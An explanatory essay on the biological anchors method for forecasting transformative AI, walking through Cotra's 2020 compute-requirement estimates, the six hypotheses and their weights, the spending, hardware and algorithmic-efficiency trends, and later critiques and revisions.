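# Measurable trends and the unknown compute requirement in forecasts of transformative AI

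## How a forecast based on computing power works

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it, so forecasters have no earlier case to go by. Some forecasts get around part of this problem by counting the arithmetic that computers carry out while developers build an AI system. The forecaster estimates how much arithmetic a transformative system would take, and then when some developer will be able to afford that much.

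The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which gave a roughly even chance of transformative AI by 2050. Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that supports work on reducing the risks from AI. The anchors are quantities from biology, such as the computation that a human brain does while growing up, which Cotra used as guides to how much computation a transformative system would need.

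### The target and the unit

The definition of transformative AI refers only to effects. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra said the world economy would grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. Open Philanthropy wanted a definition that did not depend on whether the system would be one program or many, or on whether it would have feelings. Cotra admitted that this definition lacked concreteness, and therefore used a narrower target for the calculation, a "transformative model", which is a single trained AI model that would bring about this change if people ran many copies of it. Such a model could be far better than people at some tasks and fall short of them at others.

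The forecast measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. A chip that ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s without pause would take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to carry out 10²³ FLOP. A thousand such chips would take about 28 hours. Building GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took close to 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post that looks back at Cotra's forecast. Forecasters usually compare numbers this large by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

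Nearly all of this arithmetic goes into training. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers by Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, explains training with the example of a network that learns to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. The network starts in a random state. Its developers feed it a million labelled photographs, and after each guess a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. Every guess and adjustment takes arithmetic, and each attempt takes more if the network is bigger or the task requires longer attempts. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in this process.

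A forecast of transformative AI based on compute needs a reason to treat compute, rather than new ideas or data, as the bottleneck. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that curates data on the trajectory of AI (*What is Epoch?*, 2025), gave several reasons in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report. Researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only when more compute arrived. Compute had also grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, far more than the efficiency of algorithms had. Studies of scaling had found predictable returns to training with more compute. The guide adds that compute is convenient because, unlike data and algorithms, it has a standard unit, but this convenience is not evidence that the method is right.

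The forecast assumes, as Cotra told Filan, that some amount of compute within the range suggested by biology would be enough for researchers, if they had it today, to work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. If someone gives this assumption only a 10 per cent probability, the calculation cannot give them more than a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI this century, whatever the other inputs are. Someone who thinks that AI needs a conceptual breakthrough first will reject the forecast because of this assumption, and better figures on chips or budgets will not change their mind.

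### The requirement and the means to pay for it

Cotra divided the problem into two questions, asking how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020 and in which year a developer would be able to afford that much.

Older forecasts did not separate the computing power needed to run a program from the computing power needed to train it. In the interview with Filan, Cotra described a tradition going back to the 1990s, associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, in which forecasters estimated the computing power of the human brain and then asked when a machine that powerful would fall to a price such as $1,000. This tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that a computer able to run a brain is not enough, because somebody still has to find the program. Training is the search for that program, and it takes vastly more computing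 power than running the program once found. Cotra considered the 2020 report the first thorough public attempt to estimate how much computing power the search would take.

That figure is the requirement, which Epoch AI called "significantly trickier" to estimate than affordability, the other half of the forecast. There are no past transformative models to extrapolate from, so Cotra combined six analogies with brains and evolution into one probability distribution, the requirement distribution, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020 so that later improvements in algorithms are counted only once, as part of affordability.

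Affordability has its own ingredients, all of which have a history that someone can plot on a graph. These are the trend inputs:

- Spending is the number of dollars that a developer puts into the computing for its largest single training run. Salaries and preliminary experiments do not count.
- FLOP per dollar is the amount of arithmetic that one dollar buys. It rises as chips get better and cheaper.
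- Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers often state it as a halving time. If the compute needed for a given result halves every two years, then after ten years the same result takes one thirty-second of the original amount.

Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives the training compute that a developer can buy. Multiplying again by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year gives effective compute, the amount that would have done the same work with the algorithms of that year:

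**effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency**

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute if its algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020. The forecast date is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that in 2020 the largest training run costs $10 million and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP. Suppose also that each decade spending grows a hundredfold, and FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow tenfold. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

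| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute | Efficiency gain since 2020 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10 million | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2030 | $1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2040 | $100 billion | 10¹⁹ | 10³⁰ FLOP | 100 | 10³² FLOP |

If a transformative model requires 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, developers will reach it in 2040 with a run of only 10³⁰ actual FLOP, because algorithms will be a hundred times as efficient by then. Cotra instead lowered the requirement each year as algorithms improved and did not adjust the compute figures for that progress. This gives the same result, since the requirement falls from 10³² to 10³⁰ FLOP by 2040, when $100 billion will buy that much compute.

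Effective compute in this example grows by four orders of magnitude per decade, so each factor-of-ten error in the requirement shifts the forecast date by two and a half years. If the true requirement is a thousand times smaller, the date is seven and a half years earlier, in 2032, and if it is a thousand times larger, the date is the same amount later, in 2047. A millionfold range in the requirement therefore produces a fifteen-year range in the date, which is wide but narrower than "millionfold" might suggest.

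Errors in a growth rate, by contrast, compound. If the requirement stays at 10³² FLOP but algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold every two and a half years instead of every ten, effective compute reaches the requirement in 2031, almost nine years sooner. Moving the date that far by changing the requirement alone would mean making it more than two thousand times smaller. So even when a forecaster is unsure of the requirement by many orders of magnitude, one misjudged trend can cause a larger error in the forecast.

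To turn the date into a probability, the forecaster replaces the single requirement with several possible ones and gives each a probability. For example, the requirement might have a 25 per cent chance of being 10²⁹ FLOP, a 50 per cent chance of being 10³² and a 25 per cent chance of being 10³⁵. With the growth rates in the table, the probability that a developer can afford the training run rises to 25 per cent in 2032, 75 per cent in 2040 and 100 per cent in 2047. The median is 2040, the first year in which the probability is at least one half.

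Cotra's model works in this way, but it uses a smooth distribution instead of the three invented values, and its trends eventually level off. Cotra told Filan that the model simulated the uncertainty in the compute requirement but used a single estimate for each year's spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The spread of dates in the results therefore comes almost entirely from the requirement. This fits the view that the requirement was the most uncertain part of the problem, but it isn't independent evidence for that view, because the model didn't include uncertainty in the other inputs.

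### The 2020 report and its result

The main documents are dated July 2020, and Cotra posted them on the forum LessWrong on 18 September of that year. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described the estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media. The report grew out of discussions with the AI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but Cotra took sole responsibility for the conclusions and stated that they did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The report was still a draft at the time of the interview with Filan. Cotra attributed this to exhaustion after a very long project and to respected colleagues' worry that an official-looking publication would encourage more investment in making AI powerful.

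For practical reasons, Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI was plausible within ten to twenty years, and in particular whether the chance of it by 2036 was at least 10 per cent. If so, it made sense to work with existing institutions and researchers. If transformative AI was forty or more years away, slower investments, such as educating people still at school, would look better.

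According to figures reproduced by Epoch AI, the model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052 in those figures, but Cotra remembered it as 2053 in the interview. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

These are probabilities that the training run becomes affordable, which Cotra used as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if several specialised models together transformed the economy before anyone could train a single model able to do so. It could arrive later if the compute was affordable but the right data and training environments were still missing. Cotra thought that the model probably overstated the chances in the near term, when there would have been little time to overcome unforeseen obstacles, and understated them later in the century, when researchers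 would have found other routes. Cotra considered these adjustments considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty within the model.

In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that it would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world, to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where each attempt takes days to months of thought. The forecast was that falling prices and better algorithms would lower this cost while AI companies' budgets rose, perhaps past $1 trillion, until the companies could afford the training.

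By early 2026 a median in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Astral Codex Ten reports that the dates under discussion then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and attributes most of Cotra's error to algorithmic efficiency, which had improved much faster than the report assumed. This suggests that the trend estimates were a weak part of the forecast too, not only the compute requirement. Cotra had warned Filan that algorithmic progress was probably the worst of the three trend estimates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, from 2022, notes that Cotra spent most of the time on the requirement and relatively little on the trends.

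The trends were nevertheless easier to update with new data than the requirement was. Anyone can add a new chip price or training run to a dataset, but when a training run fails to produce transformative AI, we learn only that the requirement was probably higher than the compute used. Cotra told Filan in 2021 that large datasets on algorithmic and hardware progress would be very useful, and Epoch AI began work the following year. METR, a nonprofit, publishes evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how well safeguards work. Forecasters who have dropped Cotra's median still use data from both organisations. Was the requirement really the largest uncertainty in the forecast, and could no data help estimate it? And are some parts of the work still used because they relied on measurement rather than judgement?

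## 2020: how the compute requirement was estimated

Whether data could have narrowed the compute requirement depends on how Cotra arrived at it. The third of the 2020 report's four parts sets out the calculation. Four of the six hypotheses use one formula, in which Cotra multiplies the work that a model does in a given time by the time it spends in training:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the number of FLOP that the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that go into one data point. K × P^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs.

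### The terms of the formula

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's example of a model that uses a thousand times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also reads three to four thousand words a second. That model does about as much arithmetic per subjective second as a person. The unit allows comparisons between brains and machines that run at other speeds.

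The estimate of F starts from an estimate of the brain's computation, which Cotra took from a study by a colleague, Joe Carlsmith. The central argument, as Cotra explained it to Filan, is that each synapse, or connection between neurons, fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. More complicated processes may occur inside neurons, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse to change the total much.

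Cotra then raised the figure to 10¹⁶ for a transformative model. Human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts. A camera, for example, has fewer megapixels than an eye and takes more energy to make. But a transformative model does not have to do everything a brain does, so Cotra took off one order of magnitude.

Cotra estimated the model's number of parameters, P, from F, the FLOP it uses per subjective second. The neural networks of 2020 typically performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per output. Cotra expected a transformative model to produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs every second, a range that covers the pace of speech, reading and human reactions. A model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centred the estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, about 1,700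 times as many as GPT-3 had. If F is ten times too low, the estimate of training compute is about sixty times too low, because training compute depends on F both directly and through P.

Researchers estimate K and α from scaling studies, in which they train networks of many sizes and record how much data each one needs to reach a given performance. The results lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, where α is the slope and K sets the height. Theory suggested an α of 1. The language model study that Cotra relied on most, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, pointed to 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* pointed to 1.39 across a range of tasks. Cotra chose a median of 0.8, which means that a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data.

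This is the best-measured part of the formula, although the measurements cover only models much smaller than the target. Kaplan and colleagues studied models with up to a billion parameters, and the paper on GPT-3 extended the trend to 175 billion. The slope of the trend was also uncertain. Jacob Hilton pointed out under nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a forum post about a newer scaling study, that data seemed to grow in direct proportion to parameters. For a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day, this would raise the compute requirement tenfold.

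The formula leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which a model acts. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines* quotes the appendix that defends this omission. Programs that played video games used about as much computation as the games themselves, and Cotra saw no reason for the computation used by environments to grow faster than that used by the programs acting in them.

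### What a data point is

The effective horizon length is the subjective time it takes to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked immediately, so one word is one data point. A program that plays the strategy game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student can spend an hour on a mathematics problem before looking up the answer, and an animal lives for years before it reproduces or fails to.

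Cotra told Filan that horizon length needed its own term because the scaling studies' measurements of how much data models need already reflect some difficulties but not others. If an image classifier learns whether it was right only one time in ten, it needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. Cotra was willing to assume that existing tasks had a typical amount of such noise. The difficulty is different when a task gives feedback only at the end of a sequence of steps, because the early steps can't be judged until the later ones are finished. Horizons were also getting longer. The programs that played Atari games in 2015 took account of rewards over about the next seven seconds, and by 2020 the programs that played the strategy games StarCraft and Dota took account of rewards minutes ahead. Extrapolating from past models without adjusting for this would have underestimated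 the compute requirement.

### An example: learning to learn video games

Cotra applied the formula to a much smaller goal, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. A person needs hours to play a new game well, and Cotra set H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. Mice can learn complex behaviours, but the evidence for smaller animals is less clear, so the model should be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's. Cotra assumed F = 10¹¹, P = 3 × 10⁹, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

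- Data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰
- FLOP per data point: 10¹¹ × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10¹⁴
- Training compute: 6.5 × 10¹⁰ × 3.6 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

(Cotra's text has 10¹¹ in the place of P, which would give 4 × 10²⁶, but the answer it states is the one for 3 × 10⁹ parameters.)

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training would cost $200 million. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had built such a model, since the ability was not worth that much. Nearly all the cost comes from H. If a subjective second were enough to judge each attempt, the same model would cost about $65,000, and its absence in 2020 would have been hard to explain.

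### The six hypotheses

| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with a large upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The formula, with H from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The formula, with H from 1,000 subjective seconds to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
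| Long horizon | The formula, with H from about 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution hypothesis predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The short, medium and long horizon hypotheses, together called the neural network hypotheses, hold 65 per cent of the weight. They share assumptions about model size and data and differ only in H. Their medians are approximate. Epoch AI lists 10³² for short horizons and 10³⁷ for long ones, and also reverses the weights of these two. The constants from the video game example, with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and a horizon of 32 subjective seconds, give about 2 × 10³², compared with 10³¹ from Cotra's simulation. This twentyfold difference is small relative to the width of the estimate.

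For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity. The result, 10²⁴ FLOP, was only ten times what AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had used. Because machines learned so much more slowly than people, Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, an adjustment Cotra called somewhat arbitrary. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for about ten thousand lifetimes. Babies may also start with some knowledge from natural selection, such as a sense of what faces look like.

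The genome hypothesis keeps the long horizon but reduces the model to 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, since the genome has about that many bytes and still gives rise to a brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, and tested the hypothesis with the video game example. Mice have a genome about as large as ours. If the genome set the number of data points, a model that learned new games would need 7.5 × 10⁸ of them, each an hour long, and would cost less than $3 million to train. Cotra would have expected more success at that price, because researchers had been trying to build models that learn how to learn and none of the models could yet do this.

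To estimate the computation performed over evolution, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm. About 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, make 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra thought that researchers could do better than natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations and clearer signals of success, but did not lower the figure. The figure might also be too low, because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons. Cotra described letting the two errors offset each other as "an easy fudge".

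Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that even this much computation would not be enough, and could imagine someone defending 25 per cent but not 50. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than the animal kingdom performs in one second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which biologists believe were tiny creatures resembling jellyfish. When calculating dates, Cotra let the 10 per cent chance fall to 3 per cent by 2100 to allow for breakthroughs. According to the figures Cotra gave Filan, keeping it at 10 per cent would lower the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from about 80 to 70 per cent.

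### Evidence from what nobody had built

Cotra used the absence of transformative AI in 2020 as evidence about the compute requirement. If 10²³ FLOP were enough to train it, Cotra argued, some company would already have done so, or would at least have built models with huge economic effects. AlphaStar had used about that much compute and cost around $1 million. Cotra therefore gave every requirement below 10²³ FLOP a probability of zero. Requirements above 10²⁷ FLOP kept their full probability, because companies could well not have tried a training run that large. Between these limits, the reduction in probability shrank steadily with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP kept half its original probability.

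The discount removed about 30 per cent of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10 per cent under the short horizon hypothesis and less than 5 per cent under each of the other hypotheses.

Cotra's conclusion from the absence of transformative AI depended partly on an assumption about companies. Nobody had tried a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and failed, but Cotra inferred that a company would have tried one if the reward were within reach. Some people who expected transformative AI within about five years replied that this overestimated companies' foresight. Cotra conceded to Filan that the discount "sort of" ruled out their view in advance, though not absolutely. If Cotra had not trusted markets in this way and had expected sudden progress, the forecast dates would have been at least five years earlier and perhaps ten.

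### Where judgement took over

In the report, Cotra called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty and considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. The range covers about eight orders of magnitude, and since H multiplies everything else in the formula, all of them carry over to the requirement. (In the interview Cotra named the brain's FLOP per second as the most important parameter, because it enters every hypothesis, and put the horizon length second.)

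The case for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. A model that transformed the economy would have to master new jobs or fields of science about as fast as people do, and the standard training procedure had not come close to that speed in decades of use. Cotra therefore guessed that developers would have to use this slow procedure to find a model with its own, faster way of learning, an approach researchers call meta-learning. Natural selection produced fast learning in animals by acting on generations that each lasted months or years. Judging which of two similar models learns better might take a comparable amount of subjective time.

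However, Cotra listed several reasons the horizon could be shorter. People can reward a step that looks promising without waiting for its results. Developers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train the model on those. A skill learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 study, found that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones. A long task may also contain little that takes long to learn. OpenAI's Dota program beat human players in games of about twenty minutes with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

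Most real work mixes skills with short and long horizons, so the estimate depends on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the training data goes to tasks that last one subjective second, the same fraction of what is left goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon length is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, which changes the compute requirement by a factor of about 150,000. Cotra had no data for choosing between the two values. She began the project inclined to think that the long tasks would dominate and ended it very uncertain.

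Cotra used the same kind of reasoning to weight the hypotheses. She first estimated a 90 per cent chance that the amount of compute in the evolution hypothesis, or less, would be enough, and an 80 per cent chance for the amount in the long horizon hypothesis. She then gave the lifetime, short horizon and genome hypotheses a combined 35 per cent, and the medium horizon hypothesis 30 per cent. That left 15 per cent for the long horizon hypothesis and 10 per cent for the evolution hypothesis.

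In the interview with Filan, Cotra called this "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Most critics disputed the weights rather than the individual hypotheses. Cotra tested how much the weights mattered by making them all equal. This barely changed the probability of transformative AI within thirty years, but it changed the probabilities for the next five and ten years a good deal. The result is reassuring about the median, but Open Philanthropy's decisions depended more on the near-term probabilities.

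Another difficulty with basing the forecast on biology was that the brain's computing power is the same in every decade, so someone could have made nearly the same estimate in 1960 and called it the requirement with 1960 algorithms. Cotra acknowledged this. The adjustment from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second was meant to tie the estimate to 2020, and Cotra made the distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would not change the overall picture. This protects the forecast against small errors in the starting year, but the requirement therefore contains little information about how good the algorithms of 2020 were.

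The estimate left much to judgement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises the framework but doubts that its arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Cotra defended the approach as better than the main alternative, which is to extrapolate from how impressive AI has become. People who do that can measure progress by the share of jobs automated or by which animal a program resembles, and their answers run from a few years to a thousand. Biology gave Cotra a scale in FLOP and a range of about ten to eighty years. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the narrower range contains the right answer.

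### Three meanings of "unmeasurable"

When people call the compute requirement unmeasurable, they can mean three different things.

A quantity may be **not yet measured**, meaning that an experiment could supply it but nobody has done the experiment. It may be **not observable before the event**, meaning that it has a definite value that appears only once someone has built transformative AI. Or it may be **not well defined**, so that two people with all the same facts could still give different numbers. New data help at once with the first kind, only indirectly with the second, and not with the third until people agree on a definition.

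| Part of the estimate | Kind of difficulty | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| K and α for tasks unlike language | Not yet measured | Scaling studies on many kinds of task |
| Horizon length of an existing task | Not yet measured | Training models on it and comparing the compute used |
| F, P and H of a transformative model | Not observable before the event | A transformative model |
| Whether the scaling line holds at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters | Not observable until someone trains a model that large | A model of that size, transformative or not |
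| FLOP per second of the brain | Not well defined | Agreement on which processes count as computation |
| Computation done by evolution | Not well defined, and partly not yet measured | The same agreement, and better counts of early animals |
| How far human designs lag behind natural ones | Not well defined | Agreement on what to compare |

The result in the last row depends on the measure used. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, but they cost far more to make. Estimating the brain's FLOP per second poses a similar problem. Cotra described the amount of information in the genome as "much less conceptually fraught" than the brain's FLOP per second, although the brain figure affects the result far more.

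Horizon length has all three difficulties. For existing tasks, it could be measured but had not been, and Cotra told Filan in 2021 that studying it directly would be the most valuable thing scaling researchers could do for forecasts of this kind. As a test, Cotra suggested training a model on a puzzle game with many levels, each of which takes a good player up to an hour and gives no feedback until it is solved. If training used as much compute as the formula predicts for a horizon of thirty minutes to an hour, the long horizons would look more likely. If it used much less, Cotra would shift a lot of probability to the short horizon hypothesis.

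However, the horizon length of a transformative task could not be observed in advance or measured with a puzzle game. The concept may not apply to a task that mixes many skills. Cotra was unsure whether it makes sense to ask what fraction of a model's capacity goes to each skill. In later experiments, *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023) measured how data needs vary between environments, but *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concluded that horizon length is too hard to measure accurately to be used in forecasts.

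The requirement as a whole is hard to observe because Cotra defined it in terms of 2020 algorithms, and a developer who trains a transformative model will use the algorithms available at the time. To measure it directly, someone would have to retrain the model with long-outdated methods, at perhaps a thousand times the cost, and nobody is likely to pay for that. Even after a transformative model exists, forecasters would have to infer the requirement from the compute used to train it and an estimate of how much algorithms had improved since 2020.

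### What a failed attempt would reveal

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10³⁰ FLOP and the algorithms of 2020, and the model is not transformative. In the earlier invented example, the possible requirements were 10²⁹, 10³² and 10³⁵ FLOP, with chances of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. If the attempt was a perfect test, it rules out 10²⁹, and the chances of the other two rise to 67 and 33 per cent. The median is still 10³². The failure is also not evidence for either remaining value over the other, since 10³² is twice as likely as 10³⁵ both before and after.

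A real attempt would be a far from perfect test. The requirement is the amount of compute with which researchers could succeed after roughly two to five years of trying, so a developer could have enough compute and still fail at first. The developer may have given the model feedback at the wrong intervals, made it too large for the available data, or lacked suitable training environments. A forecaster who sees only that the model was not transformative can't tell whether the developer had too little compute or made a mistake in training. If a developer with enough compute has only an even chance of success, a failure lowers the probability of a 10²⁹ requirement from 25 to 14 per cent.

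A successful training run would show that the requirement was no higher than the compute used, but a run with less compute might also have worked.

A forecaster can learn more from what an unsuccessful model can do than from the fact that it failed. Cotra estimated that the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and thought this did not obviously conflict with what they could do. The comparison is loose because there is no common test for bees and language models. But a model that learned hour-long tasks after training only on short ones would be evidence for a short horizon, even if it had no effect on the economy.

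A forecaster has to convert the run to effective compute before using any of these results. A failed run of 10²⁷ FLOP tests a requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP if its algorithms are a hundred times as efficient as those of 2020, and 10³⁰ FLOP if they are a thousand times as efficient. The evidence a failed run provides about the requirement therefore depends on the estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which is one of the trend inputs.

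## 2020: the spending, hardware and efficiency inputs

Cotra set the three trend inputs in the fourth and last part of the 2020 report, giving each a starting value, a growth rate and a ceiling. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts, describes all three as logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and flatten out as they near a maximum.

| Input | 2020 | 2025 | Growth after 2025 | Ceiling |
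|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | About $1 million | $1 billion | Doubles every 2 to 2.5 years | 1% of the largest country's GDP |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10²⁴ |
| Compute needed for a fixed result | The 2020 requirement | Varies by hypothesis | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years | A saving of 100 to 100,000 times |

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes Cotra describing these numbers as "much more tentative and unstable" than the six hypotheses about the compute requirement. She expected many readers to know more about them than she did, and supplied a spreadsheet where they could enter their own numbers.

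### Spending

The most expensive training run in a published paper was AlphaStar's, at roughly $1 million. Cotra guessed that companies had already spent $2 million to $8 million on unpublished models. She thought a run of at least $20 million was quite likely by the end of 2020, and one of $80 million by the end of 2021. Her forecast for 2025 was $1 billion. Growing from $1 million to $1 billion in five years takes ten doublings, or one every six months.

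*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, collects the evidence for that pace and compares Cotra's inputs with those of other forecasters. Cotra relied on the recent growth of the largest training runs, which OpenAI had charted in 2018, and on the resources of companies such as Google. She thought several companies were excited enough about deep learning to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced only promising research. Her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million.

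Cotra had no trend to extend beyond 2025, so she estimated what a company could raise if it expected to build a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and the market value of large technology companies was about ten times their cash. Cotra assumed such a company could borrow 10 to 50 per cent of its market value, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. By 2040, a company might therefore spend hundreds of billions on the whole project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the total to between two and ten times the cost of the final run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

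Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years means a doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounds this to two years in the text, and Hadshar used a version of the model with 2.5 years.

Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3 per cent a year. She based this limit on government megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 per cent of one year's American GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6 per cent over its four peak years. Past spending on AI therefore supports only the first five years of the projected spending path, and the rest depends on a judgement about how much companies and governments would risk on one project.

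### Hardware prices

Cotra started from the price of renting a V100, an Nvidia chip, at about $1 an hour, and assumed that a training run would get a third of the chip's rated speed. This gave about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. (In 2022 she revised the starting price, because the V100 was already on its way out and large companies paid less.)

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, a compromise between two past rates. Until the mid-2000s the price had halved every one to two years, but from 2008 to 2018 it halved only every three to four. She thought the recent slowdown was more informative than older data, since it probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. She still chose a rate faster than the recent one because the earlier trend had lasted much longer and had survived changes of technology, and she did not want to extend ten slow years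 over a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a large improvement on the V100.

Cotra checked the model's halving time of 2.5 years against a list of improvements that seemed possible over about twenty years, which *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises. More efficient transistors would give a factor of three. Chips designed for deep learning would give a factor of six, partly by moving less data and partly by using less precise arithmetic. If designs then changed more slowly, manufacturers could spread their costs over longer production runs, which Cotra split into three savings of a factor of two each. Together these improvements give a factor of 144. A halving time of 2.5 years would give 256 over the same period, so the list accounts for somewhat slower progress, with a halving time of about 2.8 years.

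The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is a little over six orders of magnitude above the 2025 value, about half as many as the industry had gained in the previous sixty years. Cotra thought hardware would probably exceed this ceiling eventually, perhaps through optical computing, but left this out of the forecast.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that a halving time of 2.5 years is too optimistic and that prices would keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits. It gave an 80 per cent chance that the hardware milestones would come later than Cotra predicted. One reply pointed out that the price of computation in general may not be the right measure, since specialised chips could reduce the cost of AI training faster than that of other computing. Another reader noted that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles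 about every four years. If that continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual economic output by around 2080, so the industry would have to leave the exponential trend well before then.

The disagreement over the halving time changes the projected price of computation after twenty years by only a factor of about five, less than one order of magnitude. Computation becomes about 50 times cheaper over that period if its price halves every 3.5 years, and 256 times cheaper if it halves every 2.5 years. Over fifty years the difference grows to a factor of about fifty.

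In a passage quoted by Hadshar, Cotra called the hardware figures "most likely to be knowably mistaken". She explained that most of her other estimates had more absolute uncertainty, but semiconductor professionals regularly wrote detailed forecasts of hardware costs, and she had neither read them nor interviewed a hardware expert. A few weeks of reading might have reduced the uncertainty in the hardware figures.

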